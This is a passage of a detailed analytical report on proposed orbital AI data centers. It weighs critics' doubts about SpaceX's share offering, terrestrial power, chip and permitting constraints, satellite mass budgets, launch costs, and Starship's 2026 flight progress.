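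Andy Lawrence of the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, argued in *Musk's moonshot project faces astronomical challenges* (2026) that the biggest hurdle for orbital data centers probably lies on Earth. Small nuclear reactors, carbon capture and eventually fusion could start to ease the shortage of power in the 2030s and 2040s, when most experts expect orbit to become competitive. A ten-year delay in orbit would also give data centers on Earth ten more years to improve, a point most of the forecasts leave out. Reactors and fusion plants could be late too.

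The critics also disagree about the worst technical obstacle. The Breakthrough Institute puts radiation and replacement first and says almost nothing about heat. Lawrence calls cooling a major challenge, and Jornet told Fortune that researchers were still looking for ways to remove the heat. Patel thinks radiation is less catastrophic than people expect, because Google's AI chips did well in a ground test. The institute distrusts that test because Google used only protons of a single energy.

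### The suspicion about the share offering

Several critics suspect that the plan exists mainly to sell shares. Farrar made the most detailed case for this in Via Satellite on 18 February, four months before the sale. Farrar argued that satellite internet is too small and grows too slowly to justify the $1.5 trillion valuation SpaceX then expected, and that Starlink would never need more than one or two Starship flights a week, even with hundreds of millions of subscribers. Musk wants daily or hourly flights. In theory, a million AI satellites would justify both the valuation and that many flights.

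Farrar added that xAI was reportedly using up $1 billion of cash a month, while SpaceX's cash flow was reportedly only $1 billion to $2 billion for the whole previous year. SpaceX could not pay for xAI without outside money. In the same discussion, Juan Cacace of the consulting firm Access Partnership called the figure of one million satellites partly "a marketing angle". When the magazine asked whether the purchase was good for SpaceX's investors, he said no, but added that it was probably good for xAI's.

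Breakthrough Journal called a publicity campaign for the offering "just as likely" an explanation as a sincere wish to speed up progress. The offering went ahead in June and raised $85.7 billion, the most in history, according to The Nightly. Later that month, Tokos (2026) wrote in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, for the Brookings Institution, that SpaceX had relied on the idea of orbital data centers in its offering despite open questions about cooling.

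Altman made the charge more bluntly in July, when, during an exchange of insults on X, he accused Musk of selling stock-market investors on "short-term space datacenters" (Daring Fireball, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk Argue Over Who's Running the Bigger Scam*, 2026). Musk replied that SpaceX would start flying them in 2027. A flight that year would not show investors whether the satellites can make money.

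Andrew Cavalier of ABI Research gave Via Satellite a reason to doubt this suspicion. He said he would have been skeptical if SpaceX were alone, but he saw more than temporary hype because large companies across several industries were making similar announcements. Google, for example, does not need orbital data centers to sell its shares. But its interest does not mean they will soon be cheap. Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, said they could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, published in November.

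A stronger reply is that motive cannot settle the question. A radiator sheds the same amount of heat whether its owner wants to serve AI users or raise a share price. Farrar's facts also fit a sincere plan, because a company that has built a huge rocket and lacks cargo for it has a strong reason to make orbital data centers work. Other people in the debate have interests too. Altman competes with xAI, and Philip Johnston, who told CNN that all new AI data centers would be in orbit within ten years, runs Starcloud, which wants to build them. Motive is a good reason to check a company's unmeasured figures, such as AI1's specifications, before relying on them.

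The plan might be useful even if it fails. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Wardenclyffe in Space* (2026) compares it to the tower that Nikola Tesla built to send electricity through the air to the whole world. The project failed, but the work leading up to it produced several of Tesla's most valuable inventions. The comparison is less comforting for shareholders, because Tesla had described the tower to the banker J.P. Morgan as a transatlantic communications station, and Morgan withdrew his money when he understood its real purpose.

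### Who disagrees with whom

| Question | More favorable to the plan | Less favorable |
|---|---|---|
| When will orbit cost no more than the ground? | Musk: cheapest of all by February 2029 | Deutsche Bank: close to parity well into the 2030s; Nishball and colleagues: late 2030s |
| When will orbital data centers be in real use? | Bader: regular deployment between 2029 and 2031 | Altman: not at scale this decade; Howard: truly large ones in the mid-2030s; Curlee: not even by 2035 |
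| Is physics the obstacle? | Deutsche Bank: no, engineering is | Turyshev: physical constraints are prohibitive for now |
| Must Earth run short of power first? | Forethought: no, cheap launches and lighter hardware could be enough | Patel: yes, for most computing to move |
| Is radiation a decisive problem? | Patel: less than people expect | Breakthrough Journal: yes, with current chips |
| How should AI companies get more power? | Musk: build in orbit | Breakthrough Journal: turbines, nuclear plants and faster permits |
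| Why is SpaceX doing this? | Patel: a bet on the one future in which xAI wins | Farrar: to support a high valuation |

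## Whether the ground is running out of power for AI

Testing Musk's claim that Earth cannot supply enough electricity for AI means asking whether companies could get the power by waiting a few years or paying more. If they could, they face a delay rather than a fixed limit on supply.

### Grid queues, turbines, tariffs and permits

Musk told Patel about four obstacles: grid operators take years to connect a new site, the wait for gas turbines runs past 2030, American tariffs make imported solar panels expensive, and large solar farms need permits. Evidence from later in 2026 supports him on the first two.

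Before a grid operator connects a new power plant or a very large customer, it studies whether the lines and substations can handle the added power. In many American regions this takes up to five years, according to Forethought. Nishball and colleagues put the wait at roughly seven years for data centers in northern Virginia, which is on PJM, a grid covering 13 states. Vinod Khosla, an investor who favors on-site generators, wrote in Fortune (2026) that more than 2,600 GW of proposed projects were waiting to connect, over twice the capacity of the existing U.S. grid.

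That number is less alarming than it looks, because most projects in such queues are power plants and batteries. A long queue means plenty of developers want to sell electricity, and many of them apply for more connections than they will use. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) similarly argues that America has the electricity for its data centers but struggles to deliver it to them.

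The equipment is scarce too. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from the research institute NYU DRI, reports that the wait for a transformer has grown to four or five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. Nearly half of the 12 GW of American data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, and the utility AEP Ohio had stopped connecting new data centers. This is probably the best recent evidence for Musk's position.

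Musk was also right about turbines. GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines on order at the end of June, up 16 GW in three months, and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had nearly 70 GW on order and quoted waits of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). A turbine reserved for 2031 would arrive about two years after the latest date in Musk's forecast for orbit.

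But a backlog measures how far orders have exceeded deliveries, and manufacturers can add capacity. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production by 50% by 2030. In November, Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* described a slight slowdown in the market.

Tariffs and permits are political choices that governments can reverse. Breakthrough Journal argues that short-term supply constraints like these are driving most of the current interest in orbit. The constraints are also largely American. According to Tech Trenches' blog post *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, China added 434 GW of wind and solar power in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large power plants and storage of every kind. The post warns that the two counts cover different things.

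In *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, Ma cites an estimate by the bank Macquarie that China's AI industry will need only 1 to 5% as much power through 2030 as the country added in the past five years. For the United States, the figure is 50 to 70%. That is a heavy load, since homes, factories and cars will also need new power, but it is still less than the country added in the past five years.

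### The land for a terawatt

Patel worked out how much land it would take to run Musk's terawatt of data centers, twice the average power use of the United States, on solar panels:

1 TW on average ÷ 25% capacity factor = 4 TW of panels

4 TW of panels ≈ 30,000 square miles

That is about 1% of the United States, or the size of South Carolina. Forethought's estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometers for 100 GW works out to between 19,000 and 39,000 square miles for a terawatt, so Patel's figure falls in the middle. The reader's estimate of 45 square miles per gigawatt works out to 45,000 square miles.

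Land therefore doesn't limit the country as a whole, though it could limit particular places. The same reader pointed out that solar works best in the South, so using 1% of the country's land could mean using 5 to 10% of certain regions.

Speed is a bigger problem than area. Building 4 TW would take about nine years at the rate China added wind and solar in 2025, and 75 years at the American rate. But nobody needs a terawatt soon. Patel put the power use of all the world's AI data centers at about 20 GW. In *AI energy use*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, puts the data centers' total capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025.

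Patel's area estimate also leaves out the cost of storage. Forethought assumes that a data center running only on solar panels would need 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries for each kilowatt it draws, enough for several days of bad weather. For a terawatt of data centers, those batteries would cost $14 trillion at Forethought's price of $175 per kilowatt-hour. The chips and other computer hardware would cost more, about $25.6 trillion.

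### Chips before power

Figures from Nishball and colleagues support Patel's argument that chips are harder to scale up than power. Factories make chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, and one gigawatt of today's AI hardware uses about 354,000 wafers for processors, memory and packaging. Building a terawatt of this hardware a year would take 354 million wafers, 21 times the total output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

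AI already uses much of the existing supply of chips. Nishball and colleagues expect it to use about 86% of the output of TSMC's N3 production process in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026, and about 70% of the world's capacity for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. To make more chips, a company must build a cleanroom, install the machines, and then spend months getting the process to work. More money does little to speed this up, and Nishball and colleagues see a chance of some relief only in 2032 to 2034.

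Musk knows about the chip shortage, and SpaceX and Tesla plan to build a chip factory in Austin called Terafab. It is supposed to produce a terawatt of computing a year, about 80% of it for orbit. At full planned size it would make one million wafers a month, enough for about 34 GW a year at 354,000 wafers per gigawatt. To reach a terawatt, Terafab would have to use much more efficient chips or expand far beyond its plan. Data centers need chips in orbit as much as they do on the ground, so moving them to orbit would not ease the shortage.

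The bottleneck can change, though. In March 2025, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing, a common view at the time. Fifteen months later, Nishball and colleagues found that chips had become scarcer than power. Power could become the limit again once the new chip factories open. The delays NYU DRI described can coexist with a chip shortage, because an industry can have enough power overall while many projects wait for transformers.

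Patel's argument compares how complicated chips and power plants are to make, but it leaves out the difficulty of finding places to build them. Solar panels are simple, but each new solar farm needs land, power lines and the neighbors' support, while a chip factory needs approval in only one place and can ship its products anywhere.

### Why the next gigawatt costs more

The best reply to Patel is still his reader's argument that each new solar site costs more than the last. The reader added that gas doesn't avoid the problem, because new gas plants need new pipelines, which can take a long time to build, as the Mountain Valley Pipeline did. If that is right, the next gigawatt will cost more than today's average price of power suggests. The reader thought orbit might make sense by the time AI needed 500 GW.

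Nishball and colleagues have estimated how fast the cost would climb. They divide the power supply for data centers outside China into four layers, which companies will use up more or less in order:

| Source of power | Infrastructure cost per megawatt | How much it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | $12–15 million | Enough for AI chips until about 2027 |
| Former bitcoin mines and other sites with power | $10–15 million | 8–10 GW in the near term |
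| On-site generators | $15–20 million | Tens of gigawatts a year by 2027 |
| New factories for turbines, transformers and other equipment | Over $20 million | Depends on how much companies invest |

Nishball and colleagues compare the idea that the ground is running out of power for AI to the "peak oil" theory of the 1970s, which held that the world would soon run short of oil. As prices rose, companies drilled in places that had been too expensive before, and better technology later made those places cheaper to drill. They expect electricity for AI to follow the same course, getting scarcer and more expensive without running out.

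AI companies can afford a large increase in the cost of power. Going from a $12 million grid connection to a $20 million on-site plant adds $8 million per megawatt. The computers cost about $25.6 million per megawatt by Forethought's estimate, and a megawatt of AI computing earns roughly $12 to 13 million a year, so the extra cost is about eight months of revenue. Nishball and colleagues calculate that opening a 200-megawatt site six months early is worth $400 to 500 million, which would pay for a quarter or more of the site's extra power cost.

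The reader was right that prices will rise, but nobody knows how steeply they will rise in the fourth layer, for which Nishball and colleagues give no upper figure. They say this cost will determine whether orbital data centers make economic sense.

### Local opposition

Money helps less when a community refuses to host a data center. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution told CNN's Isidore that a political backlash in many places was making approvals harder to get, and that Earth "may be becoming a complicated place" for data centers. By mid-2025, local resistance had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion in American projects, according to an industry tracker that Forethought cites.

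Residents object to higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise and pollution. Isidore cites a Bloomberg analysis that found electricity costs near data centers had risen by as much as 267% in five years, though that is the worst case among many places. Ostrovsky (2026) notes in Epoch AI's guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, that states with many data centers often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. This may be changing, because wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor blamed data centers for up to a quarter of the rise.

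A large data center can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. Forethought thinks the worry about water is somewhat overblown, since even a hundred times as many data centers would probably use a small share of the country's supply. But opponents can stop a project even if they are wrong about its effects.

In October 2026, a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year moratorium on data centers across the state, the trade publication DCD reported. Virginia has one of the highest concentrations of data centers in the country, so a ban there would matter more than almost anywhere else. Opponents are already challenging such moratoria in court as unconstitutional, according to a report by the news site Heatmap that the newsletter Faster, Please! linked to.

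Forethought expects data centers on the ground to face more obstacles as the industry expands. Of the problems Musk cites, opposition to them is the most likely to get worse with that growth. By contrast, SpaceX needed one FCC license for up to a million satellites, though Forethought warns that a huge increase in rocket launches could also lead to protests.

### Power without the grid

A company that can't wait for a grid connection can build its own power plant next to the data center. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power. Musk helped make it popular when xAI brought in mobile gas turbines to open its first Colossus site, with 140 megawatts, in 122 days.

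Forethought worked out what it would take to supply one kilowatt around the clock from two kinds of off-grid plant:

| | Solar with gas backup | Solar and batteries only |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 3.5 kW | 4.6 kW |
| Batteries | 12 hours | 80 hours |
| Gas turbine | 10% utilization | None |
| Total cost | $5,590 | $20,307 |
| Cost per megawatt-hour over five years | $128 | $463 |

Batteries make up 69% of the cost of the plant without gas and panels a quarter, so the price of storage matters more there than tariffs on panels. The last row overstates the cost of power from the solar-and-battery plant because it spreads the plant's full cost over only its first five years. Over 20 years, the period Forethought uses elsewhere for ground infrastructure, the cost would be about $116 per megawatt-hour, before interest and replacement batteries.

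Nishball and colleagues estimate that on-site power costs $110 to $170 per megawatt-hour, depending on the technology. Grid power in major American markets can cost about $150. A company that leaves the grid may therefore pay little or no more for its electricity, even though an on-site plant costs more to build.

Forethought concludes that the limits on the ground are real but none is binding yet. Ostrovsky says American power supply will "probably" keep up with data centers, because a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. He expects gas turbines to provide much of that power quickly. Solar will help too, but he warns that today's battery systems run down after a few hours.

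Companies also have alternatives to the large turbines that are sold out until 2030 or later. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 4.25-megawatt gas engines, according to SemiAnalysis. Together they can produce over 2.1 gigawatts for 1.4 gigawatts of computers, which leaves enough for cooling and some spare engines. The campus has as much computing capacity as all of SpaceX's ground sites had in June. Nishball and colleagues count six or seven separate supply chains for on-site power and do not expect them all to run short at once.

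Data centers' efforts to generate their own power have had mixed results so far. In July 2026, 59 data centers with a combined capacity of about 90 GW planned to generate some of their own power, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Only 12 projects, with 10.6 GW, planned to use it as their main supply. New Mexico's land office had just rejected a gas pipeline for a 2.5 GW campus that Oracle is building, which could delay the campus for years. A smaller site in Virginia lost its turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators while neighbors complained of burning lungs. The energy investor Jigar Shah called the approach "flimsy" and predicted that companies would never build much of what they had announced.

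Musk is still pursuing power on the ground. Axios reported that he was using gas turbines to run Colossus 2 and had bought a mobile gas turbine company that month. This partly answers the Breakthrough Institute's question about why he didn't invest in turbines.

### Signs of a ceiling

Nishball and colleagues modeled a real ceiling on the ground, which they named the "Elon Musk scenario". In it, the amount of data center capacity that companies add on the ground each year peaks in 2028, then stays low for decades, while chip factories keep expanding. Finished chips would then have nowhere to go except orbit. Before that happened, large numbers of chips would probably sit unused for lack of power, and the price of on-site electricity would probably rise far above the grid price.

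There was no visible sign in 2026 that the ground was running out of power for AI. Chips were scarcer than power by June, and on-site power cost about the same as grid power. Nishball and colleagues think data center capacity outside China could grow from 89 GW in 2026 to as much as 338 GW in 2030, though this includes some power sources that nobody has yet secured. In September, Epoch AI found that the size of the largest AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, in an analysis that includes sites planned through 2028.

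One indicator does point to a limit, but only for power from the grid. Nishball and colleagues track how much supply American grids have beyond peak demand plus a safety margin. This surplus fell from 70.2 GW in 2021 to 18.3 GW in 2025. They expect it to run out in 2027, with a shortfall of about 40 GW by 2030. Ostrovsky expects American AI data centers to need up to 100 GW by then, close to the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025.

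Data centers could close much of this gap by using less power when demand on the grid is highest. Ostrovsky gives an estimate that the grid could free up 76 GW if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down completely for about 22 hours. He adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

Some observers think AI has already reached the limit of the power available on the ground. After a data center disconnected from the PJM grid in August and made lights flicker from Washington to Chicago, 404 Media wrote that it was "physically and economically impossible" to build power infrastructure fast enough for AI. The incident is good evidence that large data centers can destabilize a grid, but it provides little evidence about how many power plants companies can build.

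SpaceX plans to have 5 to 10 GW of data centers on the ground by 2027, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that power on the ground will soon limit AI. Putting the planned increase in orbit instead would require launching 30,000 to 72,000 AI1 satellites.

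## How much rockets can lift, and at what price

Orbital data centers can grow only as fast as rockets can lift them. The number of flights depends on how much computing each ton of satellite provides, and the launch cost depends on what SpaceX spends, or charges, per kilogram. Patel roughly estimated the weight of such a satellite part by part, so readers can see which assumptions affect the total most.

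### Patel's mass budget

For each watt of computing, a satellite needs about one watt of panel and one watt of radiator. Patel estimated how much power a kilogram of each part can handle:

- Solar panels: 200 watts. Most missions fly panels that produce about 30 watts per kilogram, and the state of the art is 150. Some companies are aiming for more than 500 with thin-film cells. Patel called his own figure generous.
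- Computers: 1,452 watts. He had heard that an Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips that draws 132 kW, weighs about 100 kg without its cooling equipment. He added 10% to the power for lasers and other electronics.
- Radiators: 320 watts. He assumed aluminum panels that weigh 2 kg per square meter and run at about 60°C.

Watts per kilogram don't add up across the parts, but kilograms do, so the sum has to work in kilograms per kilowatt:

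| Part | Watts per kg | Kg per kW | Whole satellite if this part weighed half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 200 | 5.00 | 119 W/kg |
| Computers | 1,452 | 0.69 | 89 W/kg |
| Radiators | 320 | 3.13 | 103 W/kg |
| These three together | 113 | 8.81 | |
| Chassis | | 2.94 | 97 W/kg |
| Whole satellite | 85 | 11.75 | |

Patel allotted a quarter of the satellite's mass to the chassis. The panels, computers and radiators make up the other three-quarters and weigh 8.81 kg per kilowatt, so the whole satellite weighs 8.81 ÷ 0.75 = 11.75 kg per kilowatt, which is 85 watts per kilogram. Lasers and other electronics use 10% of that power, leaving about 77 watts per kilogram for the chips.

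According to Patel, Starlink satellites produce roughly 50 watts per kilogram, and companies developing orbital data centers are aiming for 100, the figure Musk assumed in February. The Starlink figure is uncertain. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, also calculated 50 for the newest model, the V3, from a mass of 2,000 kg and 250 square meters of panel, but assumed that the panels convert 30% of sunlight. At the 250 watts per square meter that BGR gave for AI1, a V3 would produce only 31 watts per kilogram.

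### Why the panels matter most

Halving the weight of the panels would increase the power per kilogram of Patel's satellite by 40%, compared with only 4% for halving the weight of the computers. The panels' weight is also the hardest to predict. With the panels most missions fly, which produce 30 watts per kilogram, his satellite would provide 20 watts per kilogram. With the best panels available it would provide 72, almost exactly the figure SpaceX has published for AI1. Reaching 100 would take panels of about 270 watts per kilogram, or radiators of about 550, if nothing else changed.

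Lighter panels also cost more. Patel could not find prices for the next generation, so a satellite that is cheaper to launch could still be more expensive overall.

The computers add little to the satellite's weight in Patel's budget only because he assumed such a light rack. At Pueyo's estimate of 16 kg per chip, which includes cooling and other equipment, a 72-chip machine would weigh about 1,150 kg, and the whole satellite would drop to 47 watts per kilogram. Some of that weight is cooling gear that radiators would replace, so the right figure is probably between 47 and 85, depending on how much of a ground rack SpaceX can leave out.

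Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, estimates a much heavier satellite, at 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt (17 to 29 watts per kilogram). The panels, batteries and radiators alone come to 29 kg per kilowatt, compared with 8 kg for Patel's panels and radiators. Turyshev's satellite carries batteries for eclipses and extra panels to offset the output that panels lose as they age.

The two designs need similar areas of panel per kilowatt, though. Turyshev's has 5.6 square meters per kilowatt, and AI1's 600 square meters work out to 5 per kilowatt of average computing power. The difference is in the weight per square meter. The Starlink V3s that SpaceX launched in the autumn weigh 8 kg per square meter of panel, by van Berkel's figures, counting the whole satellite. An AI1 would weigh about 3 to 3.5 kg per square meter. It needs no large internet antennas, but it has to carry a rack of chips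 and get rid of much more heat through its radiators. SpaceX has built thousands of satellites and may well manage this, but it would have to cut the weight per square meter to less than half the V3's.

AI1's design may also be growing. In October, Jin (2026) reported in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that the satellite would have more than 250 kW of panels and a wingspan of over 75 meters, up from 150 kW and 70 meters in the June design. If the chips still average 120 kW, each watt of computing now needs two watts of panel, twice what Patel assumed. That change alone would lower his budget to 53 watts per kilogram. If SpaceX has also enlarged the computer, the ratio may not have changed much.

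### From kilograms to launches

Musk's target for Starship is 150 metric tons per flight to low Earth orbit. With Patel's satellite, the number of flights is:

85 W per kg × 150,000 kg = 12.75 MW per flight

1,000 MW ÷ 12.75 MW = about 78 flights per gigawatt

Patel rounded 12.75 MW down to 10, which gave him 100 flights per gigawatt and 10,000 flights to put up 100 GW in a year. Without the rounding, the total is about 7,800, or one launch every 67 minutes instead of every 53. The choice of satellite makes a bigger difference:

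| Satellite | Watts per kg | Flights per GW | Flights for 100 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turyshev | 17–29 | 227–393 | 22,700–39,300 |
| Starlink, Patel's figure | 50 | 133 | 13,300 |
| AI1 | 70 | 95 | 9,500 |
| Patel | 85 | 78 | 7,800 |
| Musk's assumption | 100 | 67 | 6,700 |

SpaceX has not listed AI1's mass, and its figure of 70 kW per ton could refer to either average or peak power. A Starship could lift 87 of the satellites if the figure refers to average power, or 70 if it refers to peak power. In the second case, a gigawatt of average computing power would take 119 flights. Both counts are based on weight alone and assume that the folded satellites fit inside the rocket.

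A stronger rocket would reduce these flight counts by a quarter. According to Forethought, SpaceX says that a later version called Block 4 will lift 200 tons, which would bring AI1 down from 95 flights per gigawatt to 71. Van Berkel's lower count of about 50 depends on both the 200-ton rocket and Musk's figure of 100 watts per kilogram.

The orbit, however, reduces the payload, because a rocket can carry less toward the poles than toward the east. The satellites would also have to climb the last part of the way under their own power. Starship's first two orbital flights went to altitudes below 300 km, and SpaceX's license for Starmind covers altitudes from 500 km up.

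SpaceX would have to keep launching satellites after the constellation was complete. If each satellite lasted five years, about as long as a Starlink, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million working. At 87 per flight, that is about 2,300 launches a year, or more than six a day.

### What a launch costs and what a customer pays

Launching Patel's satellite costs about $17.60 per watt at a launch price of $1,500 per kilogram, $2.40 at $200 and $1.20 at $100. Launching AI1 costs about $21.40, $2.90 and $1.40 per watt at the same prices. A dollar per watt is a billion dollars per gigawatt, so a fall from $1,500 to $100 per kilogram would save about $20 billion on each gigawatt of AI1s, nearly as much as the computers cost.

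Estimates of today's launch price vary widely. Forethought and Pueyo use about $1,500 per kilogram, Patel gives about $2,500 for Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, and Turyshev's comparison with the public price of a Falcon 9 implies about $3,400. The estimates differ partly because SpaceX's own cost for a flight is lower than the price a customer pays, which also has to cover SpaceX's profit and the money it spent developing the rocket.

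Turyshev used the price for a customer who buys a whole Falcon 9 launch. Forethought calls its $1,500 per kilogram a launch cost, and its estimates for Starship count only what SpaceX would spend. The price per kilogram also depends on how much the rocket carries. A $60 million flight would come to $3,000 per kilogram with 20 tons on board and $4,000 with 15. The $1,500 figure is close to the one often quoted for a fully loaded Falcon Heavy, a larger SpaceX rocket, so some writers may have taken it from there.

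This difference gives SpaceX an advantage over other companies that want to compute in orbit. If Starship costs SpaceX $100 per kilogram and SpaceX charges customers $200, a rival with a satellite as light as Patel's would pay $1.20 more per watt than SpaceX. However, launching its own satellites costs SpaceX somewhat more than $100 per kilogram if they displace a paying customer, because it loses the income from that customer.

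Forethought estimated the cost of a Starship flight by assuming that SpaceX spends $90 million to build each rocket and up to $5 million to operate and refurbish it for each flight. The cost per kilogram then depends mainly on how many times each half flies. The last column gives the launch cost per watt for Patel's satellite:

| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kg | Cost per watt |
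|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tons | $475 | $5.60 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tons | $228 | $2.70 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tons | $93 | $1.10 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tons | $51 | $0.60 |
| 50 | 50 | $4.8 million | 150 tons | $32 | $0.40 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tons | $19 | $0.20 |

The payload falls as SpaceX reuses more of the rocket, because each stage has to keep some fuel for landing, but the savings easily outweigh the lost payload. Once the booster flies ten times, the upper stage accounts for $30 million of the $41 million that each flight costs, so recovering it too brings the cost below $100 per kilogram. After about 25 flights, further reuse saves little money per watt. Fuel and ground operations cost about $2 million per launch, so the cost cannot fall much below $13 per kilogram with a 150-ton payload.

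The $100 that Pueyo expects is therefore what Starship would cost SpaceX after about ten flights of each half. The $200 in van Berkel's calculation would be close to SpaceX's cost if it could reuse only the booster, and about double its cost if it could reuse both halves ten times. All these Starship figures are forecasts.

### Starship in December 2026

Starship made a lot of progress in 2026. SpaceX launched the first of its Version 3 rockets on 22 May (Spaceflight Now, *Musk praises "epic" Super Heavy-Starship launch*, 2026). Flight 13 followed on 24 July and ended with a "hard" splashdown of the booster (Spaceflight Now, *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight*, 2026).

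Flight 14, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit and the first to deliver working satellites. Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii* (2026) describes a flight that succeeded despite several faults. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early during the ascent, but the upper stage still released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. SpaceX then brought the upper stage down in the Pacific after three hours, short of the six orbits planned. Neither stage flew again, because both came down in the sea.

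Flight 15 lifted off on 13 November with another 26 V3 satellites. SpaceX had planned to catch both the booster and the upper stage with the mechanical arms on its launch tower, but it sent the booster into the sea because of safety concerns (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*). The upper stage released its satellites (Sexton, 2026, *Starship Test Flight 15 Has a Clean Launch but No Tower Catch*). On 14 November, SpaceX caught an upper stage at the tower for the first time (MacDonald, 2026, *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time*). The stage had been in flight for 22.5 hours (Aviation Week, 2026, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*).

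This catch was probably 2026's most important step toward cheap launches, since the upper stage is the expensive part to lose. But SpaceX had not yet flown the same upper stage twice. How much work a second flight takes will depend on the heat shield. Its underside gets hotter than 1,400°C on the way down, and Musk has called a reusable shield the "biggest remaining problem" for Starship.

SpaceX has more experience recovering and reusing boosters. According to Dinner (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*, it had recovered three Version 1 boosters and reflown two of them, but had not yet recovered a Version 3. Boyle also counts three catches, while Spaceflight Now's report on Flight 14 lists four.

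SpaceX has not yet shown that Starship can carry 150 tons. At van Berkel's figure of 2,000 kg per satellite, each batch of 26 V3s weighed about 52 tons. SpaceX may have chosen a light load for a test, so this weight is weak evidence of the rocket's limit, but it allows a first estimate of cost. By Forethought's figures, a flight that loses both stages costs $95 million. Flight 14 would have cost about $1,800 per kilogram, more than the $1,500 that Forethought gives for launches today. At 52 tons per flight, SpaceX would need about 275 flights to launch a gigawatt of AI1s.

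### Thirty ships, flown every thirty hours

The four flights of 2026 were 63, 66 and 46 days apart. At that pace, SpaceX would make about six flights a year, while launching 100 GW of Patel's satellites in a year would take about 7,800 flights.

On the August earnings call, Musk said SpaceX would "probably a year from now" be making at least one flight a day, according to Wall (2026) in *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)*. A daily Starship flight carrying 150 tons of AI1s would add 3.8 GW of computing a year, less than SpaceX plans to have on the ground by 2027.

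Patel asked Musk what a launch every hour would look like. Musk answered that SpaceX could do it with as few as 20 or 30 ships, if each could fly again after about 30 hours. He added that SpaceX was preparing for 10,000 launches a year, and perhaps for 20,000 or 30,000. The arithmetic for the smaller number holds up:

8,760 hours in a year ÷ 30 hours = 292 flights per ship

292 flights × 30 ships = 8,760 launches a year

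At 12.75 MW per flight, that would put 112 GW into orbit in a year. Twenty ships would lift about 74 GW, or 99 GW if each carried 200 tons per flight.

The harder part is getting a ship ready again in 30 hours. Musk explained that the interval depends on how long a ship has to circle the Earth before its path crosses the launch pad again. If a ship's flight lasted 22.5 hours, as Flight 15 did, SpaceX would have only 7.5 hours to inspect it, load it, stack it on a booster and fill the rocket with about 4,500 tons of propellant. SpaceX's fastest turnaround for a Falcon's reusable booster is nine days, and that booster never goes through the heat of a return from orbit.

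SpaceX would have to replace the 30 ships in service as they wore out. If each lasted 25 flights, it would have to build 350 a year to keep up 8,760 launches a year, close to the 365 ships a year it has discussed as an eventual goal. If each lasted 100 flights, it would need 88. The most-flown Falcon booster has made 33 repeat flights, and about 15 is typical, so keeping 30 ships in service would require either ships that last much longer than Falcon boosters or a factory that builds nearly one a day.

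SpaceX also needs more launch pads and permits. In September it had two Starship pads in Texas and was building three in Florida. With all five working, each would have to launch a rocket every five hours for SpaceX to reach one launch an hour. In May, the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses rocket launches, allowed no more than 145 Starship flights a year from SpaceX's sites, less than half the number needed for Musk's daily flights. Those 145 flights could carry about 1.5 GW of AI1s a year at full loads, though Forethought, which appears to assume heavier satellites, estimates roughly 0.5 GW. Forethought expects regulators to raise the limit because the current American government favors commercial spaceflight.

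Forethought described a slow path and a fast path. On the slow path, Starship does not become rapidly reusable until mid-2030. In 2031, SpaceX has 18 ships that each need six days between flights, and their 1,095 launches carry about 4 GW. The same launches would carry 11.5 GW with full loads of AI1s. On the fast path, SpaceX has at least 48 ships by early 2028, flies each about once a day, and has up to 100 GW in orbit by the end of 2030.

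The fast path assumed that Starship would begin deploying V3 satellites in 2026, which it did in September, and that it would be rapidly reusable by 2027. To stay on that path, SpaceX would have to catch a Version 3 booster, refly an upper stage and go from one launch every two months to several a day, within little more than a year of its first upper-stage catch.

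## Getting rid of heat

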